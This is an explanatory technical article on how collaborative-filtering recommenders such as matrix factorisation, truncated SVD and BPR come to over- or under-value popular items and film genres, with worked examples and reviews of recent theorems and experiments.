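# Popularity and genre bias in collaborative-filtering recommenders

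## How a collaborative-filtering recommender scores items, and what under-valuing a group means

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops, music services and film sites all use them. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides these systems into two families. Content filtering matches a description of each item, such as a film's genre and cast, to a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering uses only recorded behaviour. For example, it recommends films liked by people who agreed with the user about past films. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it fails for new users and items because they have no recorded behaviour.

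Collaborative filtering ranks some groups of items, such as certain film genres, lower in people's lists than their ratings would justify, and ranks other groups higher. This happens even though the calculation does not use genre labels.

### Ratings, clicks and empty cells

A collaborative-filtering recommender works from the user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Much of the research on genre bias uses tables from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research group. The 2023 release, MovieLens 32M, holds 32,000,204 ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users, on a scale from half a star to five stars (GroupLens, 2023). Those ratings fill only about 0.18 per cent of the table's 17.6 billion cells. The much older MovieLens 1M is denser. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details* lists 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 users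 on 3,706 films, which fill about 4.5 per cent of the cells.

Most cells are empty because no one watches all 87,585 films and most visitors do not stay long. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) sampled 10,000 fairly active users and found a median of 102 ratings per user. They estimated that the typical user's history on the site spans about 16 hours.

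The filled cells are also concentrated in a few very popular films. In this literature, a film's popularity means how many users have interacted with it, not how highly they rate it. Most researchers, including Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (2024), call the many lesser-known films the long tail. When Smucker and Chamani removed films with fewer than ten ratings from MovieLens 32M, along with television series and some other entries, the catalogue shrank by nearly two thirds, but the total number of ratings fell by less than 1 per cent.

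Star ratings are explicit feedback, because the user states an opinion. Most services have far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing times, which they log automatically. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) points out that when a user has not bought an item, implicit data does not show whether the user dislikes it or would buy it later. Researchers often convert MovieLens stars into implicit data, using different rules. Smucker and Chamani count ratings of four stars and up as positives, while *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Caverlee, 2021) counts every rating as a sign of interest, even a single star.

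### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation fills in the empty cells by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The score for a user and an item is the inner product of their two lists: multiply first number by first number, second by second, and add up. With two numbers apiece, four users and three films might look like this:

| | Film A (3, 1) | Film B (1, 2) | Film C (2, 1) |
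|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| User 2 (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| User 3 (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| User 4 (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 5 |

User 4's score for film A is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. (The twelve scores come from an example in Shah's University of Washington lecture, *Recommender Systems* (2024).) Fitting the model produces the users' and films' numbers without assigning them meanings, and people interpret them afterwards if they can. If the first number stood for action and the second for romance, user 1 would care only about action and user 3 only about romance, which would fit the table's ranking of film A first for user 1 and film B first for user 3. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found that the first factor ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads. So the embeddings can capture something close to genre even when the data contains no genre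 labels.

Real models use more numbers, 20 to 100 in Koren and colleagues' account. For star ratings, fitting means choosing user lists p(u) and item lists q(i) that make this sum small over the cells with a known rating r(u,i):

Σ ( r(u,i) − p(u)·q(i) )² + λ( ‖p(u)‖² + ‖q(i)‖² )

The λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting the few ratings it has too closely. Koren and colleagues also add offsets for how generously each user rates and how well liked each film is. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, then the model's estimate of his rating for *Titanic* starts at 3.9, before it is adjusted for his tastes.

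Two models recur in the study of genre bias, and they treat the empty cells very differently.

**Truncated SVD.** The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any real matrix A into a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries run from largest to smallest (Althoff, 2020, lecture slides). Keeping only the first k entries and their vectors gives the k-factor approximation to A with the smallest squared error. The SVD is undefined for a matrix with missing entries, so *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023), which used this model in its test of film genres, filled in every missing rating with the mean rating and kept the top 64 vectors.

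Filling the gaps this way is simple but a little crude. In a table as sparse as MovieLens 32M, more than 99% of the entries would be the same invented value, and a little-watched film's column would be almost entirely filler. Koren and colleagues warn that inaccurate filling can distort the data considerably. SVD also overfits. Rendle and colleagues found that its rankings got worse as they added dimensions, both on shop purchases and on a Netflix sample. SVD is better treated as a transparent test case than as a stand-in for what a large streaming service runs.

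**BPR.** Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which Rendle and colleagues devised for implicit data, gives up on predicting the value in a cell. It trains on comparisons instead. Each training example has a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, and training pushes the score s(u,i) above s(u,j). With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss to minimise is

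−Σ ln σ( s(u,i) − s(u,j) ) + λ‖Θ‖²

where Θ stands for all the embeddings together. If the chosen item leads by one point, the example adds 0.31 to the loss. If it trails by one point, it adds 1.31. Since only differences enter the main term, a BPR score has no unit. A 4 from this model does not mean four stars, and adding ten to all of one user's scores would change nothing about that user's list. Nor does "chosen" mean "liked". When Rendle and colleagues tested the method on Netflix, they threw the stars away and predicted which films people would rate at all.

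### Judging a ranked list

Either way, the system sorts items by score and shows the top few. The usual measure of how good the order is is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It multiplies the outcome of each listed item, such as its star rating, by a weight that shrinks down the list, commonly 1/log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list gets 1. Suppose a user rates two films 5 and 3. In the right order the sum is 5 + 0.63×3 = 6.89, and in the wrong order it is 3 + 0.63×5 = 6.15, which gives an NDCG of 6.15/6.89 = 0.89. An NDCG close to 1 therefore doesn't always mean that the order is good.

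### Shown less, found less, or scored too low

The claim that a recommender is unfair to documentaries can mean several things, which the literature has not always distinguished. It may mean that documentaries reach the top of people's lists less often than other films do. It may mean that the recommender shows users a smaller share of the documentaries they would like than of the other films they would like. Or it may be about the scores. Korevaar and colleagues call a group under-valued when its items turn out better for users than other items with about the same score, and over-valued when they turn out worse.

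These can differ completely. Here is an invented list for one user, who sees only the top three items. The last two columns show two different sets of ratings the user might give.

| Place | Film | Score | Ratings, case 1 | Ratings, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thriller | 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Documentary | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Thriller | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Thriller | 3.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Documentary | 3.7 | 4 | 5 |
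| 6 | Thriller | 3.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Documentary | 3.3 | 2 | 3 |

The visible list includes one of the three documentaries and two of the four thrillers, so documentaries are shown at a lower rate. If a rating of four stars or more counts as liking a film, the user likes two of the documentaries and all four thrillers, and the list shows half of the films they like in each genre. This is true in both cases.

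Each documentary, however, ranks just below a thriller with a score only 0.1 higher, so the two should be about equally good. In case 1 the documentaries average 1.33 stars less than those thrillers, so the genre is over-valued despite being shown less. In case 2 they average 0.33 stars more, so the genre is under-valued.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two groups of items have the same spread of predicted scores, from 1.6 to 3.0, yet one group takes most of the recommended places. They also criticise equal exposure. In their example, users like items from one group twice as often as items from the other, eight matches to four, so if both groups get the same number of places, the better-liked one gets too few. They advise aiming for equal exposure where the "items" are people, such as job candidates, and for equal success in reaching interested users where they are films or songs.

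Of these complaints, only under-valuation shows that the ranking fails at its purpose, which is to put the better film first. In case 1, moving documentaries up to even out their exposure would make this user's list worse.

"Better" here means rated higher by people who chose to watch a film and then rate it. MovieLens has no ratings from people who skipped the film, and this can affect how well a recommender appears to perform. Smucker and Chamani had 51 MovieLens users judge films they had not yet rated on the site. Under the standard test, which hides some existing ratings and tries to predict them, recommending the most-rated films ranked in the middle of 22 recommendation runs. It was among the worst when the runs were ranked by what the participants wanted to watch. A measured under-valuation therefore applies to films that people chose to watch and rate, and it may not hold for the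 rest of the tail.

When a recommender under-values a group of items, their makers lose exposure and the income that comes with it, and users who like those items get worse lists. The best figures on the harm to users concern taste for popular films, not for particular genres. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, split 3,000 MovieLens users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular films. A matrix-factorisation model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.75 stars for the group least drawn to popular films and 0.70 for the group most drawn to them. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for music and anime. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that a popular film may be popular because it is good, so recommending it is not unfair in itself.

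### Two meanings of calibration

An obvious remedy for misvalued groups is to calibrate. Unfortunately the word has two meanings in this field.

A recommender's scores are calibrated when items with score s have an average outcome of s. For example, films scored 3.7 should average 3.7 stars. If the scores are miscalibrated, a correction curve can adjust them, using either one curve for all items or a separate curve for each genre.

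Genre-proportion calibration, which goes back to Steck (2018), *Calibrated Recommendations*, concerns the mix of genres in a list. Steck argues that a user whose history contains 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list of roughly 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(g) log( p(g)/q(g) ), where p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history and q(g) is its share in the list. For this user, a list with exactly those proportions scores 0, and an all-romance list scores about 1.13, using Steck's small correction to avoid dividing by zero. To reduce the mismatch, Steck re-ranks the items, trading total score against it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on calibration and found that most follow Steck's method, typically re-ranking the top 100 candidates.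 They note that calibration can narrow the choice for a user whose history contains only one genre.

Steck borrowed the word "calibrated" from classification, where a model is calibrated if its predicted shares of each class match the real ones. The two uses are related, but the shared word is misleading because a system can be calibrated in one sense and not the other. Steck's own argument shows this. Suppose the system knows the exact probability that a user will play each film, and the user is 2.33 times as likely to pick romance as action. The tenth most likely romance film is only 2.1 times less likely within its genre than the top action film is within its own, so it is still more likely to be played than any action film. The ten most probable films are therefore all romances. Every score is correct, yet the list has no action films for a user whose history is 30 per cent action.

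A list can also have a perfect seven-to-three genre mix when the predicted scores are badly wrong, because re-ranking changes which films appear but not their scores. The "miscalibration" Kowald reports is the mismatch in genre mix, which would stay the same if every score were half a star too high.

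## How item popularity gets into the scores

Popular items dominate the lists that factorisation models produce, even though neither BPR nor truncated SVD takes an item's popularity as an input. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a matrix-factorisation model on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20 per cent of items had 86.3 per cent of the interactions in the data, but filled more than 99.7 per cent of the places in users' recommendation lists. About 150 of the 26,047 items (0.6 per cent) filled more than 63 per cent of the places.

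The figures show how strongly popularity shapes the ranking. The model may not be scoring the other items too low, though, because correct scores could also produce lists this lopsided, as with Steck's romance fan.

### A popularity layer in everyone's scores

Lin and colleagues took the full table of predicted scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and split it by SVD into a sum of layers:

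Ŷ = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + σ₃p₃q₃ᵀ + …

Each layer has a number p(u) for each user u, a number q(i) for each item i, and an overall strength σ. The layer adds σ × p(u) × q(i) to user u's score for item i. The training data were zeros and ones, and any MovieLens rating counted as a one.

They then compared q₁, the item numbers of the strongest layer, with the items' popularity using the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. They observed a cosine above 0.98 on MovieLens 1M, Douban and the news site Globo. This held for plain matrix factorisation and for LightGCN and XSimGCL, two models that blend each embedding with those of its neighbours in the user-item table before taking inner products. It also held for three loss functions, including BPR.

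In a table of zeros and ones, the leading layer has no negative numbers, so it raises the scores of popular items for every user, though more for some than for others. The later layers can raise an item's score for one user and lower it for another, so they carry most of the information about taste.

Suppose a popular film scores 0.6 for a user, all of it from popularity. A niche film gets 0.2 from popularity and 0.5 from matching the user's taste, so it ranks first with 0.7. If the model underestimates the taste part as 0.3, the niche film's score drops to 0.5 and the popular film ranks first, even though popularity contributes the same amount to each score as before.

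### Few dimensions and short training

Why would a model underestimate taste? Lin and colleagues give two reasons.

The length of the embeddings affects how much popularity influences the scores. If each embedding has d numbers, the table of inner products has at most d layers. As in truncated SVD, the best fit keeps the strongest layers, which include popularity, and drops the weakest. When Lin and colleagues shortened the embeddings of a MovieLens model, the leading layer's share of the total (σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σ², where the σ are singular values) rose, and so did the share of popular items in the recommendation lists.

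The other is training time. Gradient descent, which improves the embeddings in many small steps, fits strong layers before weak ones. For matrix factorisation with infinitely small steps, Lin and colleagues use a known theorem: a layer that starts at strength σ(0) and would end at strength s has, at time t, the strength

σ(t) = s·e^(2st) / ( e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ(0) )

If two layers both start at 0.01, with one growing toward 10 and the other toward 1, they reach 9.6 and 0.03 at t = 0.5, a ratio of more than 350 to 1. By t = 3 the ratio is 12 to 1, close to its final value of 10 to 1. So if training stops early, the model has learned nearly all of its popularity layer but little of its taste layers. In the MovieLens experiment, popularity bias was worst at the start and then declined, but many layers were still far from their final strength when training ended. Training for much longer would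 help, but it would take more computing time and could cause overfitting.

If this account is right, weakening the leading layer should help. Lin and colleagues proposed a method called ReSN, which adds the penalty β‖Ŷ‖₂² to the training loss, where ‖Ŷ‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁. Computing the penalty directly took 649 seconds per pass through MovieLens. They instead approximated q₁ with the column sums of the score table, which cut each pass to 0.18 seconds and estimated σ₁² to within 0.3 per cent.

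As β rose, popular items took fewer places in the recommendations. The method almost guarantees this, so the effect on accuracy is a better test. On MovieLens, NDCG over the top 20 places rose from 0.357 to 0.386 with an ordinary random test set, and from 0.149 to 0.175 with a test set that represented all items evenly. But on Globo, the score with the ordinary test set slipped from 0.171 to 0.168. When Lin and colleagues raised β further, accuracy fell again. Some of the popularity signal is useful, and they aim only to undo its amplification.

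### How much the theorems prove

Lin and colleagues also prove two theorems of their own, which I would not lean on as heavily as the measurements.

The theorem on alignment assumes that popularity follows a power law, meaning that the g-th most popular item has popularity proportional to g^(−α). It also assumes squared-error training and a model large enough to reproduce the data's strongest layers exactly. For α above 2, the cosine between q₁ and popularity is then at least

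√( (2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α) ), where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

This comes to 0.89 for α = 3 and 0.96 for α = 4, and it approaches 1 as popularity becomes more lopsided.

Real catalogues are much less skewed than that. With α = 3, the second most popular film would have an eighth of the top film's viewers. With any α above 2, all the films together would have less than 1.65 times the top film's interactions, but in Lin and colleagues' MovieLens data they have about 216 times as many. The paper has another bound for milder power laws, but at α = 1.5 it gives a cosine of at least 110 on the same data. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the bound's assumptions cannot all hold in that case.

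Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power-law assumption and proves bounds for any distribution of popularity. The bound that most directly extends the theorem is informative only if σ₁² falls short of the sum of all the squared singular values by less than the top item's popularity. In a table of zeros and ones, that sum equals the number of ones. On MovieLens, σ₁² would have to be more than 99.5 per cent of the sum, but the value Lin and colleagues report is about 56 per cent.

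Another of Lyubinin's bounds is more useful. Let μ be the sum of the squared item popularities divided by the number of users. If μ is greater than σ₂², then

cos² ≥ (σ₁²/μ) × (μ − σ₂²) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

With σ₁² = 100 and σ₂² = 10, the cosine is at least 0.99 when μ is 80 and at least 0.75 when μ is 20, but has no guaranteed minimum when μ is 10. The guarantee is weak when the second layer is nearly as strong as the first. For example, if a service's users form two almost equal camps with no films in common, the leading layer describes one camp, its cosine with overall popularity is only about 0.71, and capturing popularity takes two layers. Lyubinin's bounds for several leading layers at once cover cases like this. Lyubinin also expects weaker alignment where popularity is log-normal or has a cut-off tail, shapes that often fit real data better than a pure power law. These results are all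 inequalities, and Lyubinin reports no experiments on trained models.

Lin and colleagues' theorem on amplification gives a minimum for the share of users whose first recommendation is the most popular item. This minimum rises as σ₁ grows relative to the other singular values, as their account requires, but it is very loose, so the case for amplification rests on the experiments. With α = 1 and as many users as MovieLens 1M has, the other singular values would together have to be less than 0.4 per cent of σ₁ for the bound to cover a typical user.

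### Rankings that a small model cannot produce

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, linked embeddings with few dimensions to popularity bias by examining which rankings a model can produce. If each embedding is a single number, a score is the user's number times the item's number. All users with a positive number therefore get the same ranking, and users with a negative number get its reverse. When the model is fitted to real data, these are the popularity ranking and its reverse.

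A model with two numbers per embedding can rank four films in at most 12 of the 24 possible orders. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that n items with d-number embeddings allow at most n^min(K, 2d) different top-K lists. This limit matters for very small models and for long rankings. For top-ten lists from a model with 64 dimensions, the limit is n¹⁰, which is more than the number of possible top-ten lists, so it rules none of them out. The theorem also does not show which rankings are missing.

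Ohsaka and Togashi's other theorem comes closer to explaining how popularity affects scores. If a user's embedding ranks every popular film above every obscure one, a film whose embedding lies halfway between two popular films also beats all the obscure films, because its score is the average of the two popular films' scores. This happens whether or not the user would like the film. Ohsaka and Togashi prove the same for a cone of positions around the popular films, which widens as the number of popular or obscure films grows.

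They also trained iALS, a common factorisation method for implicit data, with embeddings of 64 to 4,096 dimensions on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song Dataset. The smallest models recommended items that were much more popular. Adding dimensions did not always reduce popularity bias, which was lowest at 512 dimensions on MovieLens, while accuracy levelled off at about 1,024. Some models had almost the same accuracy but recommended very different shares of the catalogue. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily choose a smaller model without noticing that it recommends less of the catalogue.

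The difference can grow once a system learns from its own recommendations. Ohsaka and Togashi trained models on half of each user's interactions, had them recommend 50 items per user, added the correct recommendations to the training data and retrained them. On MovieLens, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round, then overtook it. On the song data, the 64-dimension model kept collecting data about a small proportion of the songs. A standard test on fixed data covers only the first round.

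### Weight decay and the length of embeddings

Popularity can also enter the scores through the λ term in the loss functions, which guards against overfitting. In practice, this term works as weight decay, shrinking each embedding by a small fraction at every training step. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* that its main effect in these models is to make popular items' embeddings longer than those of other items.

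Large systems train on small random batches of interactions. In the simplest case, the ranking loss updates an item's embedding only when the batch includes one of that item's interactions, but weight decay usually shrinks every item's embedding at every step. If a batch contains a fraction b of all interactions, an item with d interactions appears in it with probability P = 1 − (1 − b)^d.

Now take a loss that depends only on the angle between user and item. Its update is perpendicular to the item's embedding, and adding a perpendicular step to an arrow always makes the arrow longer. Popular items therefore keep regaining length, while obscure items mostly just shrink. Loveland and colleagues prove a formula for the expected change in an item's squared length L². Leaving out one tiny term, it is

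−2ηλL² + P·η²(1 − c²)/L²

where η is the step size and c is the cosine between user and item. The two parts balance when L⁴ = Pη(1 − c²)/2λ, so the length settles in proportion to the fourth root of P. For batches with 1 per cent of the data, and items at the same angle to their users, that gives:

| Interactions | Chance of appearing in a batch | Length, relative to an item with one interaction |
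|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.2 |

The inner product of two vectors is their lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them. If two items' vectors point in the same direction and a user likes that direction, the item whose vector is 2.8 times as long scores 2.8 times as high.

Loveland and colleagues compared runs with and without decay on MovieLens 1M and three larger datasets. They used BPR and several other losses, including DirectAU, which depends only on angles. Under both BPR and DirectAU, item length closely followed popularity with moderate decay, but the relationship was much weaker without it. Stronger decay also widened the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular items. With too little decay, DirectAU fell behind the much older BPR on MovieLens and on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins.

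Their most informative comparison applied decay only to the vectors of items in the current batch, so obscure items' vectors no longer shrank between the batches that included them. Accuracy was the same as with no decay at all, and vector length had almost no relation to popularity. The effect therefore comes from shrinking the vectors of items that get no other update, not from shrinking in general.

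The theorem covers only angle-based losses. With a plain inner product, as in BPR, an update can make an embedding longer or shorter, so the BPR result is observed rather than proved. The effect also weakens when training uses many random items as negative examples, because obscure items then get more updates. LightGCN, which picks up popularity from its blending step, performed about the same at every level of decay.

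As a further check, Loveland and colleagues removed decay and set the lengths themselves. Their initialisation method, PRISM, gives an item with d interactions a starting length of

α·log(d + 2) + (1 − α)

With α = 1, an item with no interactions starts at 0.69 and one with 1,000 starts at 6.9. With α = 0, every item starts at 1. Matrix factorisation with α = 1 matched the tuned-decay models to within 0.12 per cent on average, which suggests that decay's main effect had been to add popularity. Accuracy fell by about a fifth in one setting, which combined a sampled-softmax loss with extra neural layers. Tuning α for DirectAU improved accuracy on unpopular items relative to popular ones by 76 per cent on average, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7 per cent.

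### BPR and the average user

*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation specific to BPR. BPR pulls an item's embedding towards the embedding of each user who chose it. For an item with 1,000 users, the average pull is close to the average of all users, while for an item with five users it depends on those particular five. Popular items therefore all move in the same direction, and the more popular they are, the further they move. BPR also pushes items away from users who did not choose them, but with random sampling this happens about equally often to every item, so it doesn't cancel the difference.

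Liu and colleagues drew a line from the average embedding of the least popular items to that of the most popular. In a LightGCN model trained on MovieLens 1M, an item's position along this line correlated with its popularity at 0.99. Some correlation was likely because the line was defined by popularity, but probably not one this strong.

Liu and colleagues' derivation is an approximation for early training, although they describe the mechanism as proved. It assumes that every comparison has a weight of about 0.5. That is right when all scores are nearly equal, but the weight falls once the model orders a pair correctly. The derivation also assumes that the average user's embedding is not zero and keeps roughly the same direction.

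A correction called DDC freezes the trained item embeddings and shifts each user's embedding along the popularity line and a taste direction. The taste direction is the average embedding of the items in the user's history that the model scores highest. A modified BPR loss sets the size of each shift, applying the taste shift when scoring items the user chose and the popularity shift when scoring items the user did not choose.

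On data from the shopping site Tmall, DDC cut the average popularity of a factorisation model's recommendations from 1,473 interactions to 967. The model's mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first correct item comes earlier in the list, rose from 0.0599 to 0.0677. Leaving the popularity shift out of the final embedding reduced this only to 0.0672, while leaving out the taste shift reduced it to 0.0591, slightly worse than before the correction. In this case, at least, most of the gain in accuracy came from making the taste part bigger, as in the example of the niche film.

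### When popularity belongs in the score

It would be a mistake to treat all of this popularity as contamination. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, studies models that use a softmax, a function that turns a user's scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Cheng proves that the best possible score for such a model is

log( p(i|u) / p(i) ) + log p(i) + a constant for the user

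where p(i) is item i's share of all interactions and p(i|u) is its share of user u's. The first term is taste: how much likelier this user is than average to choose the item. The second is popularity.

Suppose a popular film accounts for 1 per cent of all viewing and a niche film for 0.01 per cent. One user is four times as likely as average to pick the popular film and 20 times as likely to pick the niche one. The niche film suits this user far better, but the user has a 4 per cent chance of picking the popular film and a 0.2 per cent chance of picking the niche one, so a model that predicts viewing should put the popular film first.

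log p(i) is the same for every user, so it forms a single layer, whatever model produces the user embeddings. Cheng proves that there is a gap in strength between the strongest layer of the scores and the rest if this popularity layer is more than twice as strong as the strongest taste layer. If popularity changes over time, it can take up as many layers as there are periods. Whether popularity also dominates the embeddings depends on how training divides the scores between users and items, and Cheng's proof for embeddings covers only one idealised case.

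The theory also limits the average-user argument. In a softmax model, the expected pull on an item is proportional to the difference between its true and predicted probabilities, so it disappears once the predictions are right. The pull can bring popularity into the embeddings, but it does not keep raising popular items' scores indefinitely.

Cheng then added a separate term for log popularity to a model of Alibaba shopping logs, so that the embeddings no longer had to encode it. The popularity-aligned part of the learned inner products fell by 98.6 per cent. Predictions on held-out data became slightly worse, and accuracy traded off against how much of the catalogue the model recommended.

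A click model may therefore be right to rank a popular film above a niche film that suits the user better. It undervalues the niche film if it has underestimated the user's taste for it, or if the goal is enjoyment rather than clicks.

Popularity affects star-rating scores differently when the empty cells hold the mean rating, as in Korevaar and colleagues' SVD test. With 6,000 users and a mean of 3.6 stars, a film that 3,000 users rate at 4.5 on average has a filled-in column that averages 4.05. If only 60 users rate a second film, also at 4.5 on average, its column averages 3.61. An SVD that reproduces the filled table well will score the second film close to 3.6 for most users. As a result, little-watched films get scores that are too low if their viewers love them and too high if their viewers dislike them.

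## How differences in popularity become differences between genres

A factorisation model can treat genres differently even when it isn't given genre labels, because it can misjudge little-watched films, and genres differ in the size and makeup of their audiences. If a model consistently rates little-watched films too high or too low, and most documentaries are little watched, the errors add up across the genre instead of cancelling out.

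### What filling in the mean does to a genre

The effect is easiest to calculate for the SVD whose empty cells hold the mean rating m. If a share p of users have rated a film and give it r on average, its filled-in column averages

p·r + (1 − p)·m = m + p(r − m)

The film keeps only a fraction p of its distance from the mean. Here are four invented films, with m = 3.5:

| Film | Share of users who rate it | Their average rating | Column average |
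|---|---|---|---|
| Good documentary | 1% | 3.9 | 3.504 |
| Poor documentary | 1% | 3.0 | 3.495 |
| Good action film | 20% | 3.7 | 3.540 |
| Weak action film | 20% | 3.4 | 3.480 |

Viewers rated the good documentary half a star higher than the weak action film, but the columns differ by only 0.024. Two other pairs are in the wrong order, with the good action film above the better documentary and the poor documentary above the weak action film.

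An action film with a 20 per cent audience needs an average rating of only 3.52 to reach a column average of 3.504. The good documentary has the same column average but is rated 0.38 stars higher. The poor documentary is rated about 0.48 stars lower than an action film that matches its column average. The direction of a niche genre's error therefore depends on whether its viewers like it, as it does for a single film.

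The effect also varies within a genre, because a popular documentary keeps more of its lead than an equally good obscure one. A gap measured for the whole genre averages over popular and obscure titles.

The reasoning so far covers only column averages. The SVD's further factors add personal taste. Someone who has rated thirty documentaries highly has thirty cells above the mean, and the model can use that pattern to predict higher ratings for that user on other documentaries. The formula suggests the direction of a genre's error but not its size. In the test by Korevaar and colleagues, documentaries were under-valued by 0.278 stars, the expected direction for a niche genre that its viewers like.

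BPR has no mean to fill in, and the popularity effects in its scores push little-watched films down whether or not their viewers enjoyed them. If a genre has few viewers and most of them dislike it, the two models can therefore misplace it in opposite directions.

### Genres with few fans

A model can use a person's taste for a niche genre only if it keeps the layer that describes that genre. Suppose a service has three separate audiences. A thousand people have each watched the same 100 mainstream films, 200 have watched the same 10 horror films, and 50 have watched the same 20 documentaries. In a table that marks each film a person has watched with a one and every other film with a zero, each audience forms a solid block of ones. A block of a users and b films has a single layer of strength √(ab), so the three strengths are about 316, 45 and 32. A model limited to two layers keeps the mainstream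 and horror blocks, and it predicts a score of zero for every film for the documentary fans, including the documentaries they have watched.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of this. When a majority and a minority like different items, truncation removes exactly the minority's preferences across a range of cut-offs. The minority then gets popular items, even though everyone has rated truthfully. They extend the results to groups whose tastes overlap. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) reports a similar problem in principal component analysis, a close relative of truncated SVD. Less popular items depend on the trailing components, which truncation removes first.

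Fedorova and colleagues also show that changing the counts can be enough to fix the problem. If some majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, they can lift the minority's layer above the cut-off, but if they overdo it, the model treats them as members of the minority. The researchers tested this on data from the book site Goodreads, using a small language model trained to recommend books. They added niche books to the simulated histories of 80 per cent of the mainstream readers. Recommendations for the niche readers improved with no change in the books or those readers' tastes, and overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

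### Unfair errors from sincere ratings

Uneven data can cause problems even when a model has enough dimensions. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) simulated 400 students rating 300 courses. Some courses appealed mostly to women, some mostly to men, and some were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Each cell in the table below gives the chance that a student likes a course of that type, followed by the chance that the student rates it.

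| Students | Share of all students | Courses appealing to women | STEM courses | Courses appealing to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.2 / 0.05 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.35 |

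Students rate sincerely, giving +1 to a course they like and −1 to one they don't. But some types of student are rarer than others, and students differ in which courses they rate. As a result, women who enjoy STEM supply only about 14 per cent of the ratings of STEM courses, and two thirds of women's ratings of those courses come from women who don't enjoy them. For comparison, Yao and Huang also simulated four groups of equal size and a uniform 0.4 chance that a student rates a course.

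They trained an ordinary matrix-factorisation model on the ratings and compared its predictions for the remaining cells with the true expected ratings, which are 0.6 for a course type the student tends to like and −0.6 for the others. They then measured unfairness in four ways. For each course, take the average prediction minus the average true value, separately for women and for men. Call these errors w and m. The measures are averages over all courses of the following quantities:

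- Value unfairness is |w − m|, the difference between the errors with their signs.
- Absolute unfairness is ||w| − |m||, the difference between their sizes.
- Underestimation unfairness is the difference between the two groups' shortfalls, where an overestimate counts as a shortfall of zero.
- Overestimation unfairness is the difference between their excesses, where an underestimate counts as zero.

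Three invented courses show how they differ:

| Error for women | Error for men | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

All four measures were lowest with equal groups and equal chances of rating. They were higher with unequal chances alone, higher still with unequal groups alone, and highest with both. Squared error followed the same order. With both unequal, value unfairness was 0.649, more than half the distance between a liked and a disliked course type.

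The true table contains only two independent patterns, one for gendered courses and one for STEM. Each embedding had two numbers, so this model could represent everyone's taste, unlike the one in the documentary example. Yao and Huang do not isolate the cause. One possible cause is the λ penalty on large numbers, which shrinks weak patterns by a larger proportion than strong ones.

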